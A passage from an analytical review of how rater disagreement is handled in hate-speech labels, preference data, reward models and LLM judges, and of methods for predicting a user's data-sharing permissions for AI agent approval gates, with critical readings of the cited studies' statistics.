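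White raters agreed with the majority label for sentiment slightly more than Black raters did, with an average kappa of 0.42 compared with 0.37. This difference was statistically significant, but those by gender and politics were not. The racial gap is small compared with the spread within each group, where the standard deviation was about 0.26. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random white rater would have a higher kappa than a random Black rater about 55% of the time. Knowing raters' race would therefore hardly help to identify the many individuals whom the majority label fits badly.

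### The people a statement targets

A small average gap can hide a large one on particular texts. Most raters may see nothing wrong with a statement that demeans a group they don't belong to, and the group's members may be a small part of the panel. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, built a system that predicts how members of the targeted group would rate such a statement:

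1. A language model reads the statement and names the group or groups it could harm.
2. The system finds the raters whose descriptions of themselves match one of those groups.
3. A second model predicts each of these raters' scores, from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (very offensive). It reads the statement along with a few sentences about the rater's background, use of social media and opinions on toxic posts.

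Five people rated each comment in the dataset. The system's predictions of the targeted group's average rating were off by 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model with no information about the raters. When group members had found the comment at least somewhat offensive, the system's error was 0.80, compared with 0.96 for the other model. This is an improvement, but an error of more than half a point is still large on a five-point scale. The first step, identifying the targeted groups, also fails fairly often. On 100 comments that Fleisig and colleagues labelled by hand, the system named exactly the right groups 58% of the time and at least one right group 81% of the time.

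Their experiments also show how much a description of a rater helps to predict that rater's score:

| Information given to the model | Average error for one rater's score |
|---|---|
| Text only | 0.88 |
| Text and gender | 1.0 |
| Text and political leaning | 1.0 |
| Text and race | 0.88 |
| Text and opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem | 0.87 |
| Text and all demographic traits | 0.79 |
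| Text and all survey answers | 0.79 |
| Text, demographic traits and survey answers | 0.69 |

No single demographic trait did better than the text alone, and some did worse. A model can ignore a useless trait, so small differences in the table may only reflect variation between training runs. Combining many traits helped. Asking people for their views on online content helped just as much as asking about their demographics, and it is less intrusive.

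### Between hateful and offensive

Raters may agree that a post is bad but disagree about how bad. In HateXplain, a public dataset of 20,148 posts, three paid raters labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo reanalysed these labels in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) and found that raters disagreed on 48.7% of the posts in the training set. The test set had 950 disputed posts, and on 405 of them (42.6%) every rater chose either "hateful" or "offensive".

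Muhumuza and colleagues describe this as disagreement concentrated at the border between the two labels. That seems a little strong. At least one rater chose "normal" on the other 57.4% of disputed posts, so most disputes were about whether anything was wrong with the post. They also note that raters disagreed most often about posts with the majority label "offensive". But "offensive" is the middle category, so raters can disagree with it in either direction.

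It is also unclear how many of these disputes reflect sincere disagreement rather than mistakes. Suppose everyone considers a set of posts hateful, but each rater clicks "offensive" by mistake 20% of the time. Three raters will then disagree on 48% of the posts. Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but for each post 20% of people sincerely consider it merely offensive. Three raters will again disagree on 48% of the posts, with the same mix of splits. Adding raters wouldn't by itself distinguish the two cases, because 20% would dissent in both.

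Muhumuza and colleagues looked for indirect evidence in the words that raters had highlighted to justify their labels. At the border, pairs of raters who chose different labels had highlighted much the same words as pairs who chose the same label. The average overlap was 0.59 for pairs who disagreed and 0.57 for pairs who agreed, where 1 means identical words. This suggests that dissenters had read the post, though they may still have chosen the wrong label by mistake. A better test would check whether some raters consistently draw the line in a different place across many posts. The dataset would allow this, since it has 106 raters with at least 50 training posts each.

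Muhumuza and colleagues then trained three versions of BERT, an older language model, to label posts. One learned from majority labels. Another learned from *soft labels*, which record the share of raters who chose each answer, so a 2–1 vote becomes 67% and 33%. The third used a separate output to predict each of the 106 raters' labels, then averaged the predictions.

| | Majority labels | Soft labels | One output per rater |
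|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy at the hateful/offensive border | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Average confidence when wrong at the border | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

They conclude that neither alternative solves the problem and that developers need to change how they collect labels, for example by using a graduated scale of harm. But the accuracy figures measure agreement with the majority label. A model that correctly predicted the dissenting rater's view would be marked wrong, so this test can't show whether the alternatives represent dissenters better. All three models often failed to match the majority label too.

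The confidence figures are more informative. At the border, any label other than the majority's had at most one vote in three. The model trained on majority labels was on average 71% confident in these other labels, and even 49.5% overestimates the share of raters who would agree. Lower confidence helps a developer only if the model is still more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, and Muhumuza and colleagues don't report that comparison.

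### Opposed preferences about assistants' answers

Raters disagree about ordinary requests to AI assistants as well as about unusually contentious subjects like hate speech. In *Diverging Preferences* (2025, first circulated in 2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied the individual answers behind two datasets used to train and test assistants. In MultiPref, four raters compared each pair of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5. The original release of HelpSteer2 had left out the examples with the most disagreement, so developers who used it saw more consensus than the raters had shown.

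Raters preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding cases where no rater had more than a slight preference. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one rater strongly preferred one response while at least one other strongly preferred the alternative.

Zhang and colleagues read samples of these pairs to find the causes of disagreement, allowing more than one cause per pair. Response length played a part in 38% of the disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, unclear requests in 20% and 22%, and errors in a response in 14% and 24%. Other common causes were formatting, taste in creative writing and how a response refused a request. They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes. This is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the responses, without asking raters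 for their reasons or having them repeat their choices. Some raters may have chosen carelessly between responses that happened to differ in length.

Asking the user would settle some disagreements among raters. One prompt in HelpSteer2 tells the assistant to pretend to be a database server. One response describes such a server, and the other starts behaving like one. Raters can reasonably disagree about which is better, but whoever wrote the prompt probably knew. For a request like this, part of the disagreement among raters comes from not knowing what the user wanted.

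Reward models scored disputed pairs much like agreed ones. One model, trained on pooled HelpSteer2 scores, put an average of 1.57 points between the two responses when raters agreed and 1.34 points when they strongly disagreed. A small gap was a poor sign of disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues compared one strongly disputed pair with one agreed pair at a time, the gap identified the disputed pair slightly less than half the time. Training on each rater's answer separately didn't help.

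Language models used as judges to evaluate assistants had the same problem. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner in 73% of the pairs on which raters agreed and 76% of those on which they strongly disagreed. When one response complied with a disputed request and the other refused, the judge chose the compliant one 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

Zhang and colleagues looked for unclear requests among the most divisive prompts in the WildBench benchmark. In six cases, one of the assistants had asked the user for clarification, and the judge marked it down in five. Six cases are very few, but the result matters for approval gates because a developer who trains an assistant against such a judge may be teaching it not to ask.

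### Five ways of combining the same ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested how different ways of combining ratings affect a chatbot. The team had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany use a five-point scale to rate 1,761 responses to prompts about gender, with about three raters per response. They then trained seven language models on five versions of the toxicity ratings and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the models' output.

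| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings, kept separate | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| First rater's rating only | −0.146 |
| Only responses with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity by about 53% more than majority voting did (0.242 / 0.158 = 1.53). Ali and colleagues take this as evidence that disagreement carries useful information. But averaging the ratings did almost as well, even though it also pools them into one label that hides who disagreed.

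Majority voting may lose the strength of people's views. If three people rate a response's toxicity at 2, 2 and 5, the majority rating is 2 and the average is 3. Only the average reflects that one person found the response very toxic. In another experiment, reducing the five-point scale to "agree" or "disagree" weakened the effect from −0.242 to −0.198, which fits this explanation.

The amount of data may also have mattered. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of responses, so the unanimous set could contain only about 15% of them. Many responses won't have a majority rating either, because three raters choosing among five answers can all choose differently.

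The experiment measured toxicity, and lower toxicity doesn't mean the model serves dissenting raters better. Some dissenters may have found a response less toxic than the majority did, and they might not want a more cautious chatbot. The evidence that GPT-4o-mini's scores are accurate is also limited. The extended version of *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports 85% agreement between those scores and two experts' judgements of 50 responses.

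### Testing the remedies

Soft labels are the simplest way to keep disagreement in the training data. On HateXplain, they slightly lowered the model's confidence in its errors but left its accuracy unchanged. Zhang and colleagues had more success with reward models that predict a spread of scores for each response. Their best version predicted preferences almost as accurately as ordinary models. It distinguished strongly disputed pairs from agreed ones 65% of the time, which is better than chance but too unreliable to be the only basis for deciding when an agent should ask. They also tried Siththaranjan and colleagues' method for training models to predict a spread, but the resulting model predicted raters' preferences on MultiPref only 53% of the time.

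Giving each rater a separate output in the model has produced mixed results. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tried it on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, with 18 raters. Their model predicted the majority label by taking a vote among all 18 outputs, and it reached an F1 of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. One reason may be that majority labels from small panels are inconsistent. If 60% of people would call a post hateful, two separate panels of three will reach opposite verdicts 46% of the time. Predicting what all 18 raters would say makes the result depend less on which three saw the post.

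The method needs many labels from each rater. The Gab raters labelled about 4,800 posts each, while HateXplain's raters needed only 50 to qualify. On the emotion dataset, where some people had labelled fewer than 100 texts, separate outputs beat majority training for only two of six emotions. When Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept only raters with more than 1,000 labels, separate outputs did better on four, though by small margins. An approval gate won't have thousands of decisions from a new user.

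Separate outputs for each rater can warn that the model may be wrong. Their disagreement can be measured as the share of yes outputs times the share of no outputs, which ranges from 0 to 0.25. On Gab posts, it averaged 0.049 when the model matched the majority label and 0.170 when it didn't. A gate could stop and ask when disagreement is this high, although a few of the model's errors came with almost no disagreement.

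*Jury Learning*, the 2022 paper by Gordon and colleagues, lets the operator choose the raters. As Fleisig and colleagues describe it, the system predicts how individual raters would judge an item. The operator specifies the make-up of a jury, and the system reports the jurors' predicted answers and an overall verdict. This makes the choice of whose views count explicit, but it gives the operator a lot of power. Suppose 70% of group A and 30% of group B would call a post harmful. A jury with eight members from A and four from B will on average vote 57% to 43% for "harmful". With four from A and eight from B, the average vote will be 57% to 43% against. Fleisig and colleagues worry that operators may not recognise which group a post targets, or may pick jurors who share their own views.

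Fleisig and colleagues' comparison with Gordon and colleagues' model also suggests that a rater's other ratings are the most useful information for predicting their score. Given only the text and demographic traits, Gordon and colleagues' model was off by 0.81 points. When it was also given the rater's identity, and so could learn from that person's other ratings, the error fell to 0.61. Adding the rater's identity didn't improve Fleisig and colleagues' own model, perhaps because a language model makes poor use of an arbitrary ID number.

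A developer could instead give the affected group's votes extra weight. Suppose the group makes up 10% of raters, 80% of its members find a post harmful, and 30% of everyone else does. Then only 35% of all raters find it harmful, and the majority verdict is "harmless". The verdict would reverse only if each group member's vote counted more than six times as much as anyone else's. With five randomly chosen raters per post, 59% of posts would have no rater from the group, so weighting would have no effect on them. The developer would have to recruit more raters from the group or predict their views as Fleisig and colleagues do.

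Recruitment is hard on raters, who are paid to read abuse aimed at them. Muhumuza and colleagues call for voluntary participation, proper pay, content warnings and mental-health support. Predicting their judgments avoids this problem but risks treating a group as if all its members thought alike. Fleisig and colleagues warn against using prediction instead of asking the people themselves.

### What speaks for majority labels

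When one rule must apply to everyone, such as whether a platform removes a post, following the majority overrules the fewest people. It also does the least harm if everyone has the same amount at stake, but not if the minority has much more to lose. Votes don't measure how much each person has at stake, but a developer who guesses can justify almost any decision by changing how much weight each group gets.

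Estimates for small groups are also unreliable. If eight out of ten raters from a group object to a post, the true share of the group that objects could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%. Fleisig and colleagues' average error ranged from under 0.35 points for comments about some groups, such as Syrians and teenagers, to over 1.52 for others, such as Russians and Australians. These extremes may well be due to small numbers of comments.

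A person's group also predicts their view only weakly. Ali and colleagues write that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, but this figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.82, so if 50% of women called a response toxic, about 45% of comparable men would. The study's largest significant difference was between age groups. If 50% of people aged 18 to 30 found a response helpful, about 37% of those aged 51 to 60 would. People within each gender, political and ethnic group tested agreed only modestly on toxicity (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44). In the study of emotion labels, matching raters to authors by age, gender and race helped similarly little.

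Majority voting also limits the influence of careless or eccentric raters, as long as people vote honestly, but paid raters may not always do so. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, argues that workers with insecure incomes often try to give the answer the client wants, for fear of losing pay. If so, some majorities reflect what raters thought the client expected.

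### Shared decisions and individual decisions

These arguments for majority labels are strongest when a decision binds everyone. Whether a platform allows a post or a chatbot explains how to make a weapon can't depend only on the user's wishes, because other people bear some of the consequences. Someone has to choose a rule, and the dispute is about whose judgements should count and how much.

Whether an agent may send the taxpayer's social security number is a different kind of decision, because it doesn't require one answer for everyone. If she says no and her neighbour says yes, the agent can obey both, so the main argument for letting a majority overrule her doesn't apply. Giving extra weight to an affected group isn't the right remedy either, since she could belong to a group in which 90% of people approve and still object because a thief used her number last year. Other people's answers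 can help an agent guess what she wants, but they don't authorize it to act against her wishes.

Developers often turn individual decisions into shared ones by training a single model for everyone. Many of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues found were about length and formatting, which users could set for themselves. A majority label is a reasonable default for these settings because a user who gets an overlong answer can ask for a shorter one. It is a poor basis for disclosing information when the disclosure can't be undone, especially if the agent can ask first.

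Some requests mix the two kinds of decision. A joint tax return, for example, contains both spouses' social security numbers. One spouse can approve the use of her own number, but neither she nor a majority of strangers can approve the use of her husband's.

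## Predicting a user's permissions from other people's answers

Wu and colleagues' own study is the closest test of whether other people's answers can predict what an agent's user wants, because they collected permissions and then tried to predict them. According to *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses their data, participants imagined that it was 2049 and they were training an assistant called MIRA. Wu and colleagues first asked them about their attitudes to privacy, to make them think about it. Each person then answered 20 permission questions about errands in areas such as travel, health and finance. Every question included a warning that the agent or its tools might request the wrong data.

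Two of the 205 recruits gave invalid responses. For the prediction test, Wu and colleagues kept only the standing answers, "always share" and "never share", and dropped both answers that included "ask me next time". They also dropped anyone who gave standing answers to fewer than five queries. This left 7,563 decisions (5,244 approvals and 2,319 refusals) from 181 people, about 42 each. They hid a fifth of the questions at a time and predicted the answers from the rest.

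### Similar users and past answers

*Collaborative filtering* is the method shops use to recommend products. It starts from a table with a row for each person and a column for each request, mostly empty because nobody has answered every request. It fills each empty cell using the answers of people who responded similarly to other requests. If the taxpayer has refused to share her bank details and passport but has shared her calendar, the method uses the choices of people with a similar pattern to predict whether she would share her social security number with a tool.

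The version in this study gives each person and each request a list of numbers. It repeatedly averages each person's numbers with those of the requests she has answered, so people who answer alike end up with similar lists. To predict an answer, it multiplies the person's list by the request's, entry by entry, and adds the results to get a score. With lists of only two numbers, for example, the taxpayer's 0.9 and −0.4 and the request's 0.2 and 0.8 give a score of 0.18 − 0.32 = −0.14. The method predicts approval if the score is above a threshold, which Wu and colleagues chose so that the method got the same proportion of approvals wrong as of refusals.

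Filtering uses the user's own past answers to select which strangers' answers to use in predicting hers, so it doesn't work if she hasn't answered anything yet. It also can't predict her answer about a type of data that nobody has been asked about.

*In-context learning* means putting examples in a language model's prompt instead of retraining the model. Here the prompt contained the person's earlier decisions, some demographic details, and what she had said about privacy and her use of AI. The model, OpenAI's o3-mini, predicted her answer to a new request and gave a confidence level. It can attempt a prediction even for kinds of data that it has no examples of.

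The combined method adds the filter's most confident predictions to the prompt, in lines like the "Deny" recommendation for the social security number. Those predictions covered 35% of requests. Adding the less confident ones made the method worse.

The table compares the methods with a rule that approves everything. The last two columns are calculated from the reported error rates.

| Method | Accuracy | Share of its approvals that were right | Share of refusals it caught | Kappa |
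|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 69.3% | 69.3% | 0% | 0 |
| No past answers | 66.9% | 83.0% | 69% | 0.31 |
| Past answers on 1–4 queries | 77.7% | 87.6% | 75% | 0.51 |
| Similar users (filtering) | 83.3% | 91.9% | 83% | 0.63 |
| Own past answers | 84.4% | 91.5% | 82% | 0.65 |
| Both | 85.1% | 92.8% | 85% | 0.67 |

Without any past answers, the model was less accurate than a rule that approves everything, but it caught about two-thirds of the refusals, while the rule caught none. A developer who looked only at accuracy would choose the rule and send out everything that people wanted to keep private.

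For a gate that acts on predicted approvals and asks about the rest, the share of predicted approvals that were right matters more than overall accuracy. On average, that share was below the earlier cut-off of 0.9 when the model had no past answers and when it had answers on one to four queries. It was 90.0% with answers on two to eight queries and 92.8% with everything available. None of these methods comes close to the stricter cut-off of 0.99.

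Users also have to do more than "one to four queries" suggests. A query can involve several pieces of data, and participants gave about 42 standing answers each, so a quarter of the available history averaged roughly eight answers. That is still little work for a gain of nearly 11 points in accuracy.

Adding other people's answers to the person's own history raised the model's accuracy by only 0.7 points, which is within the variation between test runs. But the study doesn't show how accurate predictions based only on other people's answers would be. Wu and colleagues attribute the accuracy of the version without history to participants' demographics, AI experience and privacy concerns, and the filter needs the user's past answers. The study didn't test the method many developers would try first, approving a request if most other people approved it, though its data would allow that test.

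### Where people split

Wu and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation of people's answers about each type of data. It was 0.498 for account credentials and 0.125 for music listening history. If these are yes-or-no answers scored 1 and 0, the standard deviation is the square root of q × (1 − q), where q is the share who approve, and its maximum is 0.5, at an even split. Solving for q shows that the best single rule for everyone would match about 55% of people's answers on credentials and 98% on music.

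The next table does the same for some types of data whose prediction accuracy Wu and colleagues also report.

| Type of data | Standard deviation | Best uniform rule | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbies and interests | 0.178 | 96.7% | 100% |
| Travel destination | 0.259 | 92.8% | 95.5% |
| Payment method details | 0.482 | 63.3% | 59.1% |
| Travel itinerary | 0.486 | 61.7% | 75.9% |
| Driver's licence number | 0.489 | 60.4% | 71.4% |
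| Employment details | 0.498 | 54.5% | 63.6% |

Personal information has little room to improve predictions about hobbies and destinations. It helps much more on the divisive types, with gains of 9 to 14 points on three of the four, but even then the method was wrong about a quarter to a third of the time. On payment details, always predicting a refusal would have done slightly better than the combined method, which wrongly predicted a refusal for 87.5% of the approvals. These mistakes are fairly harmless if the agent asks the user whenever it predicts a refusal, but they make the agent less useful.

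These comparisons are rough. The reported percentages for payment details are consistent with a sample of only 22 decisions, 8 of them approvals, so one more correct prediction would have raised the accuracy by almost five points. It is also unclear which answers the standard deviations include. For social security numbers, the standard deviation of 0.475 implies a 66–34 split, while the withholding rate of 46.3% implies 54–46, perhaps because the standard deviation leaves out one-time answers, which the withholding rate includes.

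Wu and colleagues are more optimistic about how alike people are. They report that about 70% of pairs of people who answered the same requests had similar preferences on at least 60% of data types. The 60% threshold is low, since two people who each approved 69% of requests at random would agree on about 57% of them.

### Acting only when confident

A developer can avoid the hardest cases by acting only on confident predictions. The first two columns below show the highest accuracy each method reached and how many cases it decided at that accuracy. The last column shows the implied accuracy on the remaining cases.

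| Method | Share of requests decided | Accuracy on these | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar users (filtering) | 27.3% | 95.8% | 79% |
| Own past answers | 18.8% | 89.9% | 83% |
| Both | 25.9% | 94.4% | 82% |

Wu and colleagues' headline result is 94.4% accuracy, but filtering alone was more accurate and decided slightly more requests. The language model's confidence was a much weaker guide to accuracy than filtering's. Its most confident predictions, made from the person's own history, were only about seven points more accurate than its others, compared with 17 points for filtering. Other people's answers may therefore be more useful for choosing which requests an agent can handle without asking than for improving the predictions themselves.

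Part of that advantage could come from easy requests. If the high-confidence quarter consists mostly of music, hobbies and fitness goals, a list of harmless data types would do nearly as well, without modelling anyone's preferences. Wu and colleagues don't say which requests are in that quarter, or how many of the remaining errors were wrong approvals. They suggest leaving the most divisive data types out of automatic prediction, and setting different cut-offs for different users or areas of life.

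### The users it works for

The combined method averaged 97.6% accuracy for the best-predicted fifth of users and 69.7% for the worst-predicted fifth, a gap of 28 points. With about 42 decisions per person, chance would produce a gap of roughly 15 points even if the method were equally accurate for everyone, so chance explains only part of the difference.

For the fifth of users whose permissions were predicted least accurately, only 69.2% of predicted approvals were right, compared with an average of 92.8%. If an unwanted disclosure is ten times as bad as a permission prompt, acting on those users' predicted approvals does about three times as much harm as asking. Developers could not identify these users by their trust in AI or their concern for privacy, since they didn't differ significantly from better-predicted users on either.

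Users did differ in how consistent they were. One shared data freely for smart-home, travel and health errands but mostly refused for social, financial and shopping ones. The method got 49% of that user's decisions right, because it kept applying habits from one area to another. It got 98% right for a user who approved at nearly the same rate everywhere. The first user's choices are reasonable. An approval gate ought to recognise someone who shares freely in general but guards her finances, and the taxpayer may well be such a person.

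### The answers that were left out

All these accuracies are for requests to which people had given a standing answer, either "always" or "never". Across the eight areas of life, 33.8% of answers were "always" and 10.7% were "never". In the other 55.5%, people said yes or no for that one time and asked the assistant to check again next time. Wu and colleagues excluded these answers. They also excluded people who asked to be consulted nearly every time, because those people had too few standing answers to qualify.

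An agent in use would have to deal with these requests too. If the combined method approved them as often as it approved the others, only about 41% of its automatic approvals would be for data the user had agreed to share without being asked. The real figure could be higher, since the method might be less confident about these requests, but nobody has measured it.

Many of the remaining approvals would be disclosures that the user doesn't mind in themselves, but she would still have lost the chance to check. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) treats wanting to be asked as a separate preference. A person who has told an agent to book a ride to the airport may still want it to ask before it books. A classifier trained only to separate "always" from "never" can't learn that preference, because its training data contain no examples of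 it.

### When people side with the model

A developer can ask users to describe their preferences instead of inferring them from past answers. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, tried this with smartphone permissions, such as a taxi app's access to the microphone. In their study, 307 people in the United States and Britain wrote a short privacy statement and then made a total of 14,682 decisions about 14 well-known apps. Two language models decided the same requests, first without each person's statement and then with it.

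| Model | Match with the person, no statement | Match with the person, own statement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 70.4% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 67.4% | 69.9% |

Refusing every request would have matched 56% of decisions. People's written statements improved the model's match with their decisions by only a few percentage points on average, but the effect varied widely. One person's match rose by 55 points and another's fell by 33. People with simple, strong views gained most, such as a participant who wrote that they grant apps every permission they want. The statements reduced the match when people's decisions contradicted what they had written.

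Past answers helped in Wu and colleagues' study, but not here. When Groschupp and colleagues added eight of each person's decisions to the prompt, agreement fell by about a point. The model became stricter, making fewer wrong approvals and more wrong refusals. Perhaps it could already infer from the statements roughly how cautious each person was, which is mainly what a handful of decisions would reveal.

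Groschupp and colleagues also went back to the participants, showed them some of the personalised model's decisions with its reasons, and asked whether they agreed. In 611 of these cases, the participant had originally allowed what the model denied, or the reverse. Participants now agreed with the model in 48.6% of the 611 cases, stood by their own choice in 42.1%, and were unsure in the rest.

This could mean that many of the original answers were mistakes and that the model was more accurate than it looked. Groschupp and colleagues partly rely on this reading when they estimate that the model was right 79% to 99% of the time, depending on the type of request. But participants saw an argument only for the model's decision, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether its decisions were correct or just persuasive.

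When the model agreed with a participant's first answer, the participant later changed it in only 0.4% of 539 cases. If careless answers were common, some of those matches should have been accidental, and participants would have corrected them. The rarity of such corrections looks like deference to the model. But participants were selective about which arguments they accepted. They changed their minds in about 60% of cases where they had allowed access and the model argued against it, compared with only 27% where they had refused and the model argued for access. A better test would show some participants an equally well-written argument for the opposite decision.

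Timing also matters for an approval gate. If the agent acts because the user would probably change her mind after reading an explanation, it acts before she has made that decision.

Groschupp and colleagues also tried requiring near-certainty before the model could allow access, while letting it refuse on much weaker grounds. They report that it could then handle 64% of requests without allowing anything the user had refused. However, it seems to have avoided wrong approvals by approving almost nothing. The personalised model refused about 65% of all requests, and 70.4% of those refusals were correct, which is also the accuracy they report at this setting. The system spares users some prompts, but in 30% of the cases it handles, it blocks something they wanted.

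### Reasoning from earlier decisions

Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, use past answers more cautiously. Their method, ARIEL, decides a new request only if an earlier decision implies the answer. If someone let an agent give a bank her full social security number to open an account, she should also accept giving the same bank part of the number for the same purpose. The method has four steps:

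1. A language model ranks types of data by how sensitive they are to this user, recipients by how far she trusts them, and purposes by how well they justify sharing. It bases the rankings on her earlier answers and fills the gaps with general norms.
2. For a new request, the method finds earlier requests that differ from it in at most one respect.
3. An earlier approval carries over if the new request is no riskier on the ranking that differs. An earlier refusal carries over if the new request is at least as risky.
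4. The majority of these carried-over answers decides. If there are none, or they tie, the agent asks the user.

Flemings and colleagues tested this on two existing surveys, one about smart-home assistants and one about student records. For each person, they used 60 answers as the history and tried to predict 10 others. The table gives F1 scores for approvals, as percentages. "Norms" means the model's prompt contained general rules drawn from all participants' answers.

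| Survey and model | Norms | Own answers | Own answers, only where ARIEL decided | ARIEL | Share ARIEL decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart home, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1 | 81.8 | 87.0 | 87.2 | 76% |
| Smart home, GPT-5 | 58.4 | 79.0 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 76% |
| Student records, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.5 | 69.9 | 78.7 | 84.1 | 56% |
| Student records, GPT-5 | 51.2 | 74.0 | 82.0 | 84.8 | 53% |

The first two columns are the closest this literature comes to directly comparing predictions from other people's answers with predictions from the user's own, and the user's own answers work much better. Approving everything would score about 52 on the smart-home survey and 63 on student records, so the norms barely beat that baseline on the first and fell below it on the second. The comparison is somewhat unfair to other people's answers, because a short list of rules is a crude summary of hundreds of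 people's responses. Collaborative filtering would have made better use of them.

Flemings and colleagues say that ARIEL cuts errors by up to 40.6%. That figure compares ARIEL's score on the 1,603 requests it decided with an ordinary prompt's score on 2,961 requests, including many hard ones that ARIEL passed back to the user. On the same 1,603 requests, an ordinary prompt that included the person's past answers scored 82.0 and ARIEL scored 84.8, which is about 16% fewer errors. With Gemini on the smart-home survey, there is almost no difference.

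Much of ARIEL's advantage therefore comes from identifying when to ask the user, which is useful in an approval gate. When Flemings and colleagues gave the language models the option of answering "undetermined", GPT-5 used it for less than 2% of smart-home requests, whereas ARIEL left 24% undecided. The ordinary prompt did much worse on the requests that ARIEL left undecided, so the method was separating easy cases from hard ones. A user can also trace each of ARIEL's decisions to the earlier answers behind it, which she can't do with a confidence score.

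The logic makes reliable predictions only if the rankings and the answers are reliable. Flemings and colleagues note that someone might mind a parent knowing her income more than her social security number, but feel the reverse about a friend, so no single ranking of sensitivity fits her. They also found participants who contradicted themselves. One refused to share bank details with a financial service for making transactions, then approved sharing them with the same service for no stated purpose. Five of the 20 errors they examined came from contradictions like this. They can't tell whether such a person made a mistake, changed their mind or had a reason that the survey didn't record.

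Past answers can also go out of date. If the taxpayer approved sending her number to a tax tool two years ago, ARIEL could extend that approval to an equally trusted tool today, even though a thief used the number last year. Her past answers are evidence about her that no stranger has, but they reflect the theft only if she has answered a similar request since. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes Hedwig, a system for coding agents that keeps learning from developers' decisions and feedback as their preferences change. Users also need a way to withdraw old approvals, and *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of such systems, found that few research designs provide one.

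### Matching the average

Language models often look better at judging privacy when researchers compare their judgments with those of people in general. For *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025), Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes had 13 language models and 677 people from 45 countries rate how private 250 texts were, from 1 ("harmless") to 5 ("extremely private"). The texts included emails, product reviews and posts about mental health, and more than 50 people rated each one.

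People agreed with each other only modestly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39. The models agreed strongly with the average human rating. Their agreement with individual people was much weaker, about the same as between two people. Meisenbacher and colleagues suggest that language models may be more objective judges of privacy than humans.

The result doesn't require objectivity, since averages are easier to match than individual ratings, as in Svikhnushina and Pu's study of chatbots. If 0.39 approximates the reliability of one person's rating, a model that reproduced the average perfectly would still correlate at only about 0.62 with a single person's ratings.

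Smartphone permissions show the same gap between predicting the majority and predicting an individual. Without privacy statements, GPT-4o matched the majority on 80% of Groschupp and colleagues' requests but matched individual decisions only 66.5% of the time. A developer who reported the 80% figure would be describing how well the model predicts the majority's decisions, not a particular user's.

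The raters explained their scores using different ideas of privacy, which averaging hides. Some looked for names and places that could identify the writer, and one called every text harmless if it didn't identify anyone, whatever else it revealed. Others considered how embarrassed the writer would be, or treated mental health as private by its nature. An average score of 3 could be a compromise between these views that few raters hold. The raters were also all judging strangers' texts, and nobody asked the writers how private they considered their own words.

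### Imagined errands and paid participants

Wu and colleagues' participants had no tax return to file and no number that could leak. They may have been generous with permissions because they risked nothing, or strict because refusing had no consequences for them and the questions about privacy had put them on guard. These influences bias the answers in opposite directions, so moving the cut-off cannot correct for them.

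The participants also answered everything in one sitting. In entertainment and smart-home errands, about 85% of them either allowed everything or refused everything. Some of this uniformity may reflect firm preferences, but people working through a long list tend to repeat their last answer, which makes their history look more predictive than it would be months later. Other answering mistakes would make the methods look worse than they are, but Wu and colleagues didn't repeat any questions to measure such mistakes.

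The best check against real behaviour comes from the smartphone study. Groschupp and colleagues had some participants look up which permissions they had granted on their own phones. For 472 of these, the participant had also answered the matching question in the study, and 77.3% of the answers were "allow". Participants allowed only 40% of such requests overall, so the imagined decisions do reflect real ones. Still, in the study people refused nearly a quarter of the permissions that were active on their phones, and over a third for the camera. Groschupp and colleagues couldn't check how often people allowed permissions in the study that were switched off on their phones, because they recorded only the ones that were switched on.

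Wu and colleagues, Groschupp and colleagues and Meisenbacher and colleagues all recruited through Prolific, and Meisenbacher and colleagues accepted only people who had completed at least 50 earlier studies. Although these crowd workers were answering for themselves rather than standing in for others, they may not be typical users. They regularly give personal details to researchers they have never met, for $4.20 in Wu and colleagues' study. They may mind sharing less than most people do, or they may know more about what can go wrong.

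Collaborative filtering depends on this more than the other methods because it needs similar users to draw on. A person whose combination of habits is rare among Prolific workers will have few good matches. Something similar happened within the study. The filter made fewer confident recommendations for the worst-predicted fifth of users than for the best-predicted fifth, and 89.5% of those recommendations were right, compared with 99.5% for the best-predicted fifth. When a recommendation was wrong, the language model still tended to follow it. Wu and colleagues expect a larger and more varied pool of users to improve the matches. Such a pool would help the taxpayer only if it included enough people who share most things freely but have had their numbers stolen, and if those people's other answers distinguished them from everyone else.

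## What users say they want to be asked about

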